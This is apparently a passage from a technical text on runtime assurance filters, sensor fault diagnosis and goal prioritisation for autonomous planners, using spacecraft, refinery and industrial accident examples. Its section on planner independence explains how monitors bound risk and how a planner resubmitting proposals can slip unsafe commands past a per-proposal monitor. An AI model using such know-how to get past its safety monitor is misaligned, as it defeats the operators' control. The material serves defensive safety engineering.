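Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, simulated a 12 kg spacecraft approaching another one in orbit. Its thrusters can push with up to 1 newton (N) along each axis. The permitted speed falls with distance:

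v ≤ ν₀ + ν₁ × r.

In this formula v is the speed relative to the target in metres a second and r is the distance in metres. The constant ν₀ is 0.2 m/s, the highest speed allowed at contact. The constant ν₁ is 4n, where n = 0.001027 radians a second is the rate at which the target moves around its orbit. The limit is about 4.3 m/s at one kilometre. At 100 metres it is

0.2 + 4 × 0.001027 × 100 ≈ 0.61 m/s.

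Suppose that the spacecraft is 100 metres away and heading straight for the target at 0.55 m/s. Its margin h is 0.061 m/s. Suppose also that α(h) is h multiplied by 1 per second, and ignore the small orbital forces. If F is the thrust towards the target and m is the mass, the barrier inequality becomes

−ν₁ × v − F/m + h ≥ 0.

The first term accounts for the limit itself falling as the spacecraft gets closer, here by 0.0023 m/s every second. Solving for F gives a maximum of 12 × (0.061 − 0.0023), or about 0.70 N. The filter therefore passes a 0.5 N command from the planner unchanged and cuts a 1 N command to 0.70 N. A switching filter that looks one second ahead would also pass the 0.5 N command, but for the 1 N command it would predict a speed of 0.63 m/s, above the limit, and use the backup's command instead.

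Once the spacecraft reaches the speed limit, the inequality requires it to brake with about 0.03 N so that it slows down as the limit falls.

Dunlap and colleagues compared four filters, one for each combination of explicit or implicit checking with switching or correcting. The spacecraft started 9.85 km from the target, under a controller that did not account for the safety limits. All four filters kept the spacecraft within those limits, but their average computing times over 100 simulations differed by a factor of up to 13.

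| Checking | Intervention | Computing time | Behaviour near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit formula | Switch | 1.00 | Holds the spacecraft on the limit |
| Explicit formula | Correct | 3.25 | Slows down before reaching the limit |
| Simulated backup | Switch | 11.31 | Flips rapidly between controller and backup |
| Simulated backup | Correct | 13.33 | Looks the same as explicit correction |

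The flipping, which engineers call chattering, would wear out a refinery valve. Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit checking where engineers can define the safe set, switching where computing power is limited, and correction for operational use where the computer has enough power to run it. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) also favors correction because it can enforce several limits at once, while switching designs generally handle one or a few.

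The simulated backups covered only the next five seconds, which was enough because the speed limit already leaves room to brake. If the only rule had been "do not collide", a spacecraft at the study's top speed of 10 m/s would have needed a much longer simulation, since its thrusters take 120 seconds to stop it.

A filter also needs checking. The docking study's proof that the thrusters can always follow the speed limit compares a force of 1 N with a required acceleration of about 0.29 m/s², without dividing the force by the spacecraft's mass. For a 12 kg spacecraft, 1 N gives only 0.083 m/s², so the proof's condition fails at 10 km, the study's outer range. The error may have done no harm, because the condition at that range concerns a speed of 41 m/s, which another limit in the study forbids, and at 100 metres the condition holds easily. The same group's later inspection study divides by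 the mass.

### Five spacecraft with conflicting limits

*Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) simulated five small spacecraft inspecting a sixth. The limits covered collisions, speed, distance, pointing a sensor at the Sun, and drifting into another spacecraft after a loss of power. The speed limit was stricter than in the earlier docking study, with ν₁ equal to 2n, which held a spacecraft to 0.41 m/s at a distance of 100 metres.

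The team compared one central filter for all five spacecraft with five separate filters. Each separate filter had the other spacecraft's positions but not their next actions. The team ran 500-second simulations from 2,000 starting positions. With the central filter, the spacecraft stayed within every limit in all 2,000 runs. With the separate filters, they did so in 90.95% of runs and failed in the other 181.

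All 181 failures came from the rule that no spacecraft may be in a position where turning its sensor towards a neighbour would point it at the Sun. Each filter assumed that its spacecraft could accelerate at full thrust to avoid this, but a spacecraft facing conflicting limits could not always do so, and its neighbours did not know about the conflict. Without the rule, the separate filters also succeeded in all 2,000 runs.

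With no failures in 2,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. No planner gave commands in these runs, so they tested recovery from awkward positions more than resistance to bad instructions. The team also tested an aggressive controller that drove all five spacecraft towards the target and then away from it, but reported only one such run for each kind of filter.

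One limit, on fuel use, did not suit a barrier function. Every correction uses fuel, so a filter that capped fuel use could lose the ability to enforce the other limits. The team instead used a latched switch, which hands control to the backup and leaves it there until a stated condition is met. The backup steers the spacecraft into an orbit around the target that needs no further thrust.

When limits conflict, a filter may find no command that satisfies them all. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that can breach selected limits, with a penalty weight of around 10¹² so that it does this only when there is no other solution. At least one limit has to remain absolute. Engineers therefore have to rank the limits in advance, just as they separate a planner's hard constraints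 from its soft goals.

### Filters and trips in a plant

A refinery's safety instrumented system shuts a unit down when its column gets too hot, without examining the planner's commands. Engineers call this a trip, and operators normally have to reset the system before they can restart the unit.

If a pump fails while the unit is running at full rate and the planner does nothing, a filter could lower the feed to 72,000 barrels a day and the unit would keep most of its output. A trip would cut output to zero until the operators restarted the unit.

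Unlike the filter, the trip needs no heat calculation. Suppose the refinery has switched to the lighter crude, which brings 0.62 MW per 1,000 barrels a day, but nobody has updated the filter. With two pumps running, the filter still permits 72,000 barrels a day, so the column takes in 44.6 MW of heat with only 40 MW of cooling. The temperature rises, and the trip responds to it regardless of what the filter has calculated.

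The unit should therefore have both the filter and the trip. The filter prevents many unnecessary shutdowns, and the trip protects the unit when the filter's model is wrong. A filter that runs in the ordinary control system cannot replace the trip, because IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for it, as it does for the planner.

The filter also needs to differ from the planner. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, note that the main concern about shared failures in digital nuclear controls is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. They argue that guidance for nuclear power, aviation and space now converges on an independent check of each consequential action. They develop a product built on that principle. Their evidence ranges from a proposed rule to research papers, so the agreement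 is less formal than "converges" suggests.

### Google's cooling system

Google used several layers of checks when it gave an AI system direct control of data-centre cooling. Operators had been carrying out the system's recommendations by hand since 2016. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the automatic version. Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence and checked the rest against safety limits set by the operators. The local control system then checked the chosen action against its own limits before carrying it out.

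If the AI system broke a safety limit anyway, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the ordinary rule-based controls at any time. Google kept the AI system within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. Even so, the reported improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. Gamble and Gao don't report how often any of the safety layers had to act, so the results show that the AI system could save energy under these checks, but not how much protection the checks gave.

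*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports the next published trials, at a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months, control alternated daily between a learned controller and the existing rules. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The software could guarantee that the controller's actions stayed within 59 limits, but it could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within another 24. The building's own control system could also change an unsafe action before it reached the equipment.

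Writing the limits was hard. The facility managers could easily recognise a violation, but they had never needed to list all their rules in advance. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action. Sensors also drifted during the trials. Readings went outside some of their limits at similar rates under the learned controller and the existing rules, partly because people had set those limits too tightly. A refinery monitor would depend on the same kind of list of limits.

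*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these trials as two field experiments, not as evidence of a wide rollout. It also does not count Google's own system as reinforcement learning without a primary source confirming it. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind, describe their core algorithm as similar. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), data centres increasingly use AI for cooling, but the savings companies report are not always comparable.

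### How much the planner still matters

Runtime assurance is attractive because it seems to let engineers replace the planner without repeating the safety work. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that this is possible under certain conditions. At each step, the monitor has to produce a set of approved commands, and the planner can act only by choosing from that set. Anything else triggers the backup. The probability of ever breaking a safety limit is then at most

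α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

Each α in this sum (unrelated to the α in the barrier inequality) is the highest probability that the approved set at that step contains an unsafe command. T is the number of steps, and η is the probability that the guarantee behind the backup fails. The planner does not appear in the formula, so the bound holds even if the planner tries to cause an accident.

The sum grows with time. If α is one in a million and the planner acts every hour, the 8,760 steps in a year add almost 0.9%, which would be far too high for a refinery column that could rupture.

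Many monitors also test each proposal separately, unlike the one in the proof. Suppose such a test wrongly approves an unsafe command 5% of the time. A planner that keeps submitting new proposals until one passes has more chances to hit an error. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of k unsafe proposals passes is 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k, which is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. Planners commonly retry after a rejection, so this can happen without any bad intent. On the example unit, the monitor could fix this by publishing one permitted range for the feed, based on its own readings, before the planner makes any request.

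Even when the bound holds, the planner determines how often the backup must act and whether the task succeeds. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller rather than replace it.

A filter can keep the system safe and still hinder the planner. In the docking example, a more cautious α of 0.1 per second instead of 1 would cut the permitted thrust from 0.70 N to about 0.05 N, even though the spacecraft is still 10% below the speed limit. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (2026) reports a case of bad tuning in simulation. With one setting, the filter intervened only when the spacecraft's line of sight came near a forbidden zone. With a setting 25 times smaller, it still kept the line of sight out of the zone, but the manoeuvres took longer to settle and more of them never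 settled than with no filter.

The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the equipment's state. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) lists state estimation, model accuracy and the safety of the backup among the things a filter's guarantee depends on. A feed meter that reads low would give both the monitor and the planner a wrong value, and improving the planner would not fix that.

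Wan and colleagues show that no clever monitor can fully escape this problem. Take two situations that call for different decisions, such as two pumps running and three. Let α be the probability of approving an unsafe command, β the probability of withholding a useful one that is safe, and δ a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the readings tell the situations apart. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the readings are identical in both situations, δ is zero. A monitor that wrongly approves the full feed rate at most 1% of the time when two pumps are running must then refuse it at least 99% of the time when three are. Avoiding this requires better measurements.

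### Safe commands that ruin the mission

A filter for the example orbiter might protect its battery, temperature and pointing. It would not stop the planner from photographing the first three targets repeatedly until the memory was full, because each command would be safe. The orbiter would then have no room for images of the other seven targets.

Tsai and Hariri, in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (June 2026), studied this kind of error in simulated driving. They inserted faults into a car's high-level commands, so that it would skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its travel budget. Their monitor predicted several steps ahead and rejected any command that would make the car unsafe or the mission impossible.

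In 108 runs for each method, the car completed its mission 44% of the time with no monitor and 73% of the time with the new one. It also completed 44% of its missions with a Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety and detected none of the mission faults. A monitor that checked the mission rules only at the current moment detected 41% of the mission faults, but the completion rate was still 44% because it usually acted too late. With the new monitor, the completion rate rose from 52% when it predicted one step ahead to 72% when it predicted four.

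The improvement well exceeds the margin of error of about nine percentage points, but the researchers chose the faults, and their monitor had rules for exactly those kinds of fault. In runs without faults, the monitor also rejected some commands that would have worked, about 8% of them when it checked four steps ahead. It also needed information about the checkpoints, restricted areas and remaining budget. A monitor with that much information about the mission contains part of a planning model, which engineers also have to verify.

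In most of the remaining failures, the monitor had detected the problem in time. The backup took over in all 30 unsuccessful runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed but could not rescue the mission, and detection was late or missing in only nine. The backup could slow the car and keep it in its lane, but it could not plan a new route.

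## Detecting failed sensors and broken equipment

Planners, monitors and backup controllers all depend on instrument readings. If one of the example unit's three pumps fails and the planner is still planning for three, it can produce a plan that would stay within every limit and maximize output with all three pumps running, but that overheats the column with only two.

A better optimiser can make this worse because it uses up any margin that appears spare in its planning model. A cautious planner might have left enough spare cooling to cover the error.

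Engineers distinguish fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from diagnosis, which identifies the fault. Official investigations of three accidents show how either can fail: the overfilling of a refinery tower at Texas City in 2005, the overflow of a fuel tank at Buncefield the same year, and the crash of the Schiaparelli lander on Mars in 2016. None involved an AI planner, but a planner would have received the same wrong readings as the operators at Texas City and Buncefield and the conventional flight software on Schiaparelli.

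### Limit checks

The simplest test compares a reading with what is physically possible. On the example unit, software could reject a negative feed rate, a column temperature that jumps 40 degrees in a second, or a pressure that stays the same to the last decimal for an hour. These checks take almost no computing time and need very little information about the unit.

Schiaparelli, an experimental lander of the European Space Agency (ESA), crashed because its software mishandled a saturated sensor reading. According to ESA's inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure when its parachute opened. The sensor flagged the reading as saturated, meaning stuck at the top of its range. While the flag was set, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at that top rate, although it was swinging to and fro. As a result, the software's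 estimate of the lander's orientation was off by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.

The radar that measured the distance to the ground was working properly. To get the height, the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the angle between the radar beam and the vertical:

height = distance × cos(angle).

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a true distance of 4 km would give a height of −3.9 km. Because the lander appeared to be below ground, the software released the parachute. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) reports that the thrusters then fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the surface at an estimated 540 km/h.

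The inquiry found that the software had performed as expected. It was carrying out the right steps for a lander that had already reached the ground. ESA later recommended checks that included whether the height is negative, whether it has dropped from 3.7 km to below zero in one second, and whether a descending lander is accelerating faster than gravity allows.

A planner should treat a saturated reading as a lower bound, since the true rate may be higher. It also needs an accurate record of how long the bad data lasted. The project team believed that Schiaparelli's saturation flag would stay up for 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured the actual duration when the sensor was delivered. Had the flag stayed up for only 15 milliseconds, the error would have been just 3 degrees even at 200 degrees a second, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

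Limit checks have an obvious gap. A wrong reading passes if it is possible, and most wrong readings are.

### Voting among redundant sensors

A second sensor measuring the same quantity can expose a wrong but plausible reading. If two thermometers on the example unit's column show 120°C and 96°C, at least one is faulty, but the readings alone don't show which. With a third thermometer at 121°C, the software can use the middle value, 120°C, and report the thermometer reading 96°C for repair.

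Suppose that each thermometer has a 1 in 100 chance of being faulty at a given moment. If they fail independently, the probability that two or more are faulty is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 1 in 3,400. Now suppose that 5% of the faults affect all three together, for example because a technician has calibrated them with the same wrong setting. That adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005, which is more than the whole independent part. Buying a fourth thermometer of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

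Schiaparelli's software checked its radar against the height and speed it had calculated from its motion sensors, and the check failed for more than five seconds. The designers had considered only radar faults, so the software did not check whether its orientation estimate was wrong. It then used the radar anyway, because landing without it was impossible, and combined a correct distance with a wrong angle. The inquiry pointed out that the lander had other measurements, including its acceleration and the time since entry, which could have helped determine which source was wrong. When two sources conflict, a planner needs to consider that either could be wrong, including the one its designers trusted.

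At Texas City, the second instrument was a high-level alarm. According to the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, the 170-foot tower had a level transmitter near the bottom and a separate alarm that should have sounded at 7.9 feet, or 78% on the transmitter. The night crew filled the tower until the transmitter read 99%, but the alarm did not sound and nobody noticed. The next day, the transmitter showed the level falling while the tower was filling, and the day operator took the alarm's silence as confirmation that the level had dropped.

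A broken alarm looks the same on a screen as a working one that has not been triggered. A planner would repeat the operator's mistake if it treated an alarm's silence as evidence that the level was normal. It should do so only if the alarm sends a regular signal that it is working or has recently passed a test. Software could have found this fault during the night, since the transmitter read 99% while an alarm set to sound at 78% was silent, and both could not be right.

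### Residuals from physical balances

Extra sensors cost money, and on a spacecraft they add weight. Engineers can get some of the same benefit by using physics to predict one measurement from others. The difference between the measured and predicted values is called a residual.

On the example unit, the feed must equal the sum of the products that leave, provided that the levels inside the unit are steady. The residual is therefore

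r = feed − sum of products,

and it should be close to zero. (Engineers would balance mass, because volumes change slightly in processing, but barrels keep the arithmetic simple.) Suppose that random noise in the meters gives r a standard deviation, σ, of 1% of the feed, or 1,000 barrels a day. Software checks r once a minute and raises an alarm if it is more than 3σ, or 3,000 barrels a day, from zero.

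If the noise follows a normal distribution, it exceeds 3σ in 0.27% of checks. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so the unit gets

1,440 × 0.0027 ≈ 3.9

false alarms a day when nothing is wrong. Operators would soon ignore them, and a planner that cut the feed at every alarm would lose production four times a day for no reason.

A threshold of 5σ almost eliminates the false alarms, but it delays detection of a slow drift. Suppose the feed meter begins to read low, with the error growing by 0.1% of the feed each day. The third column below gives the time by which the chance of a first alarm reaches 50%.

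| Alarm rule | False alarms | First alarm | Alarm in half of all checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reading, 3σ | 3.9 a day | Lost among the false ones | 30 days |
| Each reading, 4σ | One in 11 days | 5 days | 40 days |
| Each reading, 5σ | One in 3 years | 2 weeks | 50 days |
| Hourly average, 3σ | One in 15 days | 2 days | 4 days |

The first alarm usually clears a minute later, so an operator may well dismiss it. If people act only when the alarm keeps coming back, the meter may drift for 50 days under the 5σ rule, until it reads 5% low. When it shows 100,000 barrels a day, the true feed is about 105,000. The two-pump ceiling of 72,000 was meant to allow for a 10% meter error, and this drift uses up half of that allowance.

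Averaging detects drift much better than checking single readings. The mean of an hour's 60 readings has about an eighth of the noise of a single one, so 3σ shrinks to 0.39% of the feed. This assumes that the noise in one minute is unrelated to the noise in the next, which is only roughly true of real meters. An hourly average is also slow to show a sudden failure, so the unit would need a high threshold on single readings for sudden faults and a low one on averages for drift.

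### What a balance would have shown at Texas City and Buncefield

The Texas City transmitter worked by measuring the buoyancy of a submerged body, which depends on the density of the liquid. It was calibrated for a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water, but by the time the tower overflowed, the hot liquid at its base was only about 0.55 times as dense. The transmitter had been fully submerged for hours, so its reading no longer depended on the level and drifted down as the liquid warmed and became less dense. Shortly after 1 p.m. it showed 7.9 feet, when the liquid stood at 158 feet. The tower overflowed minutes later, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people.

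A limit check would have passed these readings, which stayed within the transmitter's range and moved in the direction the operator expected during a start-up. They would have failed a balance check by a wide margin. That morning the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving it. The CSB concluded that probably nothing was leaving, but even the displayed figures implied that the tower was gaining about 660 barrels an hour while its level was apparently falling. With 1% noise, as on the example unit, the residual would be about 80σ. But the control system showed the two flows on separate screens and calculated no balance.

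During a start-up the tower is supposed to fill, so the simple rule that inflow equals outflow doesn't apply. The balance has to include the liquid that accumulates:

r = inflow − outflow − rate of increase in stored liquid.

A planner controlling the tower would have needed both this equation and the right settings for its instruments. The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was part of a different process. Engineers should check the sensor settings along with the planning model whenever a plant changes its feed or operating temperature.

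The gauge on Tank 912 at Buncefield stuck at 3:05 a.m. while petrol was still flowing in, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major accident hazards. The gauge's three alarms could not sound because they all used the same stuck reading. An independent switch should have closed the valves, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The installers had left the padlock off because they thought it was there to prevent tampering, and by 5:37 the tank was overflowing.

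Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the filling rate as 550 cubic metres an hour. At that rate, the tank took in about 1,400 cubic metres in the two and a half hours before it overflowed, while the gauge reading stayed the same. Suppose an alarm had compared the volume pumped in with the rise shown on the gauge, and was set to sound when they differed by 1% of the tank's 6,000 cubic metre capacity. It would have gone off within seven minutes, more than two hours before the petrol reached the top.

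Such an alarm needs a flow reading as well as a level reading. Control room staff largely lacked control over two of the three pipelines that fed the site, and they did not have enough information easily available to manage the incoming fuel precisely. A planner relying only on the gauge would have kept treating the tank as having room. It could still have used the gauge's history, because the gauge had stuck intermittently since maintenance in August and each time staff got it working again without finding the cause. A planner should give less weight to a sensor that has stuck and recovered several times than to one that has never failed.

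A residual shows that the readings conflict, but several faults can produce the same conflict. If the example unit's products add up to less than its feed, the cause may be a leak, a filling vessel or a faulty meter. If the planning model is wrong, the residuals will be too. After a switch to the lighter crude, the heat balance would be out by 12 MW at full rate even if every meter and pump were working properly.

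### How Livingstone inferred a failure

Remote Agent, the software that NASA tried on Deep Space 1, had a component called Livingstone that worked out which failure best explained the readings. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) describes how Livingstone used a model of each part of the spacecraft. The model lists the modes a part can be in and what happens in each. A valve, for instance, can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed, and nothing flows through it when it is closed. Commands move the valve between open and closed, while failures, each with its own probability, move it into a stuck mode. The models are connected, so the valve can respond to a command only if its drive electronics are on.

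Livingstone then worked as follows:

1. From its last estimate of every part's mode and the commands just sent, it predicted the new modes.
2. It compared the sensor values that those modes should produce with the values it received.
3. If they differed, it searched for the most probable failures that would agree with both the commands and the readings.
4. It reported the changed modes to the executive, which could ask it for a repair.

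Suppose the executive commands two valves to open, but fluid flows through only one. The other valve may be stuck, or its driver may have failed. If both valves share a driver, flow through the first shows that the driver works, so the second valve is more likely to be stuck.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. If each of 50 parts can be either working or broken, there are about 10¹⁵ possible states, far too many to test one by one. Livingstone cut the search down with conflicts, which are sets of parts that cannot all be working. Williams (2012), in *Autonomy Practices*, explains the method with a circuit of five logic gates, A1, A2, A3, X1 and X2. One wrong output shows that at least one of A1, A2 and X1 has failed. Another comparison shows the same for A1, A3, X1 and X2. Only four minimal explanations satisfy both conflicts:

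- A1 has failed.
- X1 has failed.
- A2 and A3 have both failed.
- A2 and X2 have both failed.

If each gate fails with a probability of 0.01, either single failure is about a hundred times as likely as either pair, so the search starts with A1 and X1. Williams's models also include an "unknown" mode that allows any behaviour, so the software can identify a part as broken without a model of how it broke.

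In the 1999 experiment, Remote Agent found that a camera would not switch off and made a new plan, because the fault broke the old plan's power limits. It also reset a faulty device, and when a thruster stuck closed, it used another way of thrusting. It traced one odd reading to a failed sensor on a switch, judged the fault harmless and carried on with the plan. This last diagnosis may be the most useful for a planner, because Muscettola and colleagues note that spacecraft sensors are often less reliable than the hardware they measure. Software that treated every reading as correct would abandon many good plans. But the engineers had simulated these faults, so the experiment tested failures that they expected.

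Livingstone's models were deliberately coarse. They used readings that other software had sorted into a few ranges, such as nominal or below nominal. This let engineers write the models before the hardware design was final, and it made the search fast enough to run on board. But if a meter drifts by 3%, its readings may stay in the nominal range. On the example unit, a diagnosis program of this kind would therefore work best if it received the residual alarms as well as the raw readings.

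### A failed pump or a failed flow meter

If the flow meter reading at the outlet of the example unit's third pump drops to zero, the pump's motor may have stopped, its shaft may have broken, or the meter may have failed. Readings from other instruments can distinguish between these causes.

| Reading | Motor stopped | Shaft broken | Meter failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow at the pump's outlet | Zero | Zero | Zero |
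| Power drawn by the motor | Zero | Low | Normal |
| Total cooling flow, from a separate meter | Falls | Falls | Unchanged |
| Column temperature at full rate | Rises | Rises | Steady |

These readings are also uncertain, so the planner has to weigh them. The pump fails 0.1 times a year. Suppose that the meter fails to zero 0.2 times a year, which makes a meter fault twice as likely at first. The column temperature then starts to rise. Suppose this happens 95% of the time after a pump failure, and 5% of the time, for unrelated reasons, when only the meter has failed. The odds of a pump failure against a meter failure become

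(0.1 × 0.95) : (0.2 × 0.05) = 9.5 : 1,

so the probability that the pump has failed is now about 90%.

The column heats up while the planner waits for that evidence. Running unnecessarily at 72,000 barrels a day instead of 100,000 for an hour reduces throughput by about 1,200 barrels, while running at full rate with two pumps for an hour could destroy the column. The planner should therefore cut the feed as soon as the meter drops to zero, even though a meter fault is still the likelier explanation, and check afterwards whether the meter was at fault.

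### Test actions

The lower feed rate gives an operator time to test the third pump by partly closing its outlet valve and watching the total cooling flow. The flow falls if the pump is delivering water and stays the same if it has failed. The test is safe in either case, because the other two pumps can remove 40 MW and the column needs only 36.

Briefly stopping the first pump would also show how many pumps were still working, because the remaining flow depends on that number. But if the third pump has failed, only one pump would be running, and it would remove 20 MW from a column that takes in 36 MW. A test action has to be safe under every explanation that is still possible, including the one the engineers think unlikely.

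A spacecraft may have to test for faults while it is already in danger. In 2024, researchers at Caltech published an algorithm for this called s-FEAST (Safe Fault Estimation via Active Sensing Tree Search). To find out which thruster is weak, the software needs to know how the spacecraft is moving, but its estimate of the motion depends on which thrusters and sensors are working. The algorithm therefore estimates the motion and the faults together.

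When the spacecraft receives unexpected data, s-FEAST takes over its computing power and builds a tree of possible futures. Some branches are test actions it could take, such as firing a particular thruster, and others are the readings that might follow, including wrong ones from faulty sensors. The algorithm selects the action that seems most likely both to identify the fault and to keep the spacecraft out of danger. Once it has dealt with the danger, it returns control to the normal software. Operators could also run s-FEAST as a check before a risky manoeuvre.

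The team tested s-FEAST on a model spacecraft that floats on a cushion of air above a very flat floor, so it drifts almost without friction, as in space. It risked colliding with a mock-up of a comet or an asteroid. The researchers then adapted the algorithm to a tracked ground vehicle. Caltech calls both experiments successful, but its announcement gives no success rates. The trials show that the method can run in real time on physical machines. They are weaker evidence about a full-size spacecraft, which has many more parts that could fail, each of which adds branches to the tree.

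Detecting an intermittent fault takes repeated tests. Suppose the example orbiter's memory loses one file in twenty. If the planner writes ten small test files and reads them back, all ten will survive 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6, and the memory will seem sound. The planner needs 59 test files for a 95% chance of catching the fault. Small files use little of the memory, but testing with them may miss a fault that affects only large pictures.

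Once a fault is diagnosed, the planner needs information about its practical effects as well as its name. Muscettola and colleagues give the example of a Deep Space 1 thruster stuck shut. The spacecraft can still turn, because its control software has a mode for flying without any one thruster, but each turn takes longer. The executive therefore reports the fault to the planner. Without that update, the planner would keep using the old turning times and schedule pictures before the camera had finished turning to its target.

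## Choosing what to give up: lower throughput and less detailed results

Once the planner has an accurate list of what still works, it may find that no plan meets every goal. It should then keep every hard constraint and choose which soft goals to reduce or drop. Engineers can have it follow a strict order of priority, choose the plan whose goals have the highest total value, or pick from an ordered list of reduced goals that people prepared in advance.

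### Limits first

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) defines the problem formally and adds a bound on the total cost of the actions. A sequence of actions counts as a plan only if it meets every hard goal within that bound.

When one of the example unit's three pumps fails, the other two can cool 80,000 barrels a day, but the planner may run the unit at no more than 72,000 on its own. The unit loses 28,000 barrels a day of throughput, and an operator who has checked the feed meter can restore up to 8,000 of that.

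If a second pump fails, the remaining 20 MW of cooling is enough for only 40,000 barrels a day. Suppose the unit's turndown limit, the lowest feed rate at which it can run, is 50,000 barrels a day. Below that rate, too little vapour rises through the column to hold the liquid on its trays. No feed rate satisfies both limits, so the unit must stop.

| Pumps running | Cooling | Most the cooling allows (barrels a day) | What the planner does |
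|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 MW | 120,000 | Runs at the unit's full rate of 100,000 |
| 2 | 40 MW | 80,000 | Runs at 72,000 |
| 1 | 20 MW | 40,000 | Stops the unit |

The output falls in steps, from 100,000 to 72,000 to nothing. *New Techniques for Meeting New Product Spec and Products Demand* (2006), a simulation study of several refineries, also found that catastrophic failures changed capacity in jumps, while environmental objectives had smoother effects. It found that a refinery with more than one crude unit was more flexible at low feed rates. If the example refinery had two half-size columns, each with a turndown limit of 25,000 barrels a day, and they shared the same pumps, a single pump could keep one column running at 36,000.

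If people class too many goals as hard, the planner may find no plan. In *Embedding planning technology into satellite systems*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues used CIRCA, the architecture that guarantees its safety goals first, to protect a simulated satellite's camera from solar radiation. In their model, radiation can ruin the camera after two units of time if the shutter is open, and closing the shutter takes one. CIRCA planned to close the shutter whenever radiation began, but keep the camera switched on and pointed at the target in case the radiation ended in time for a picture.

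If a missed picture counts as a failure, as a ruined camera does, CIRCA reports that no plan can guarantee success, because radiation can begin at any moment. People then have to relax a requirement. That answer is useful while engineers are still designing a mission, but during a radiation storm, with no contact with the ground, it would leave the satellite without a plan.

### A strict order of priority

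With a strict order, people rank the goals from 1 to k, and uᵢ measures how well a plan meets goal i. The planner first finds the plans that maximize u₁ while satisfying the hard constraints. Among those it keeps the ones with the highest u₂, and so on down the list. A lower-ranked goal can only break ties, so no gain on it can outweigh a loss on a higher-ranked one.

Telescope and satellite operators have long used a simple method to choose which observations to give up. *Choosing Objectives in Over-Subscription Planning* (Smith, 2004) describes how space telescopes such as Hubble receive far more requests than they can carry out. Schedulers usually went through the observations from most to least important, adding each one that still fitted.

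If the example orbiter's radio link deteriorates so that it can send only 4 Gbit a day, the result of this method depends on how the scientists wrote their ranking. If the ranking begins "high-resolution picture of target 1, high-resolution picture of target 2", the planner schedules four high-resolution pictures and none of the other six targets. If the scientists rank a picture of every target above detail, the planner first schedules ten low-resolution pictures, which take 2.5 Gbit. The remaining 1.5 Gbit is enough to upgrade two of them to high resolution, at 0.75 Gbit each.

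The one-by-one method works reasonably well when each observation costs the same whatever comes before it. Smith shows with a small rover example how it breaks down otherwise. The rover starts four units of energy away from each of two rocks, which are only two units apart. Scientists want a sample (three units) and an image (one unit) from the first rock, and an image (one unit) from the second. Priced separately from the starting point, the three experiments cost 7, 5 and 5 units, so a rover with eight units seems able to do only one. In fact it can drive to the first rock, take the image, go on to the second and take that image too:

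4 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 8.

Smith treats the choice of rocks as an orienteering problem, a variant of the travelling salesman problem in which the salesman collects as much prize money as possible on a fixed amount of fuel. The planner takes the solution as a suggestion of which rocks to visit and in what order, then works out the details.

A strict order can also mean giving up a lot, even when the planner follows it correctly. A third rock in Smith's example takes nine units to reach and sample. If that sample ranks first and the rover has 11 units, it takes the sample and can do nothing else. The same 11 units would have been enough for all three experiments at the nearer rocks. The planner's choice is right only if the scientists would give up those three experiments for that one.

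### Adding up the values

Scientists who would make some exchanges but not others can give each goal a value. Smith's name for problems with more goals than resources, over-subscription, has become the usual one, and planning researchers now write the objective as

maximise the sum of u(g) over the goals g that the plan achieves, with c(π) ≤ b.

Here u(g) is the value of goal g, c(π) is the cost of plan π, and b is the available amount of the limiting resource. *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions* (2022) stresses that value and cost are not comparable in this kind of problem. The planner does not need a picture's value in gigabits, because gigabits appear only in the limit.

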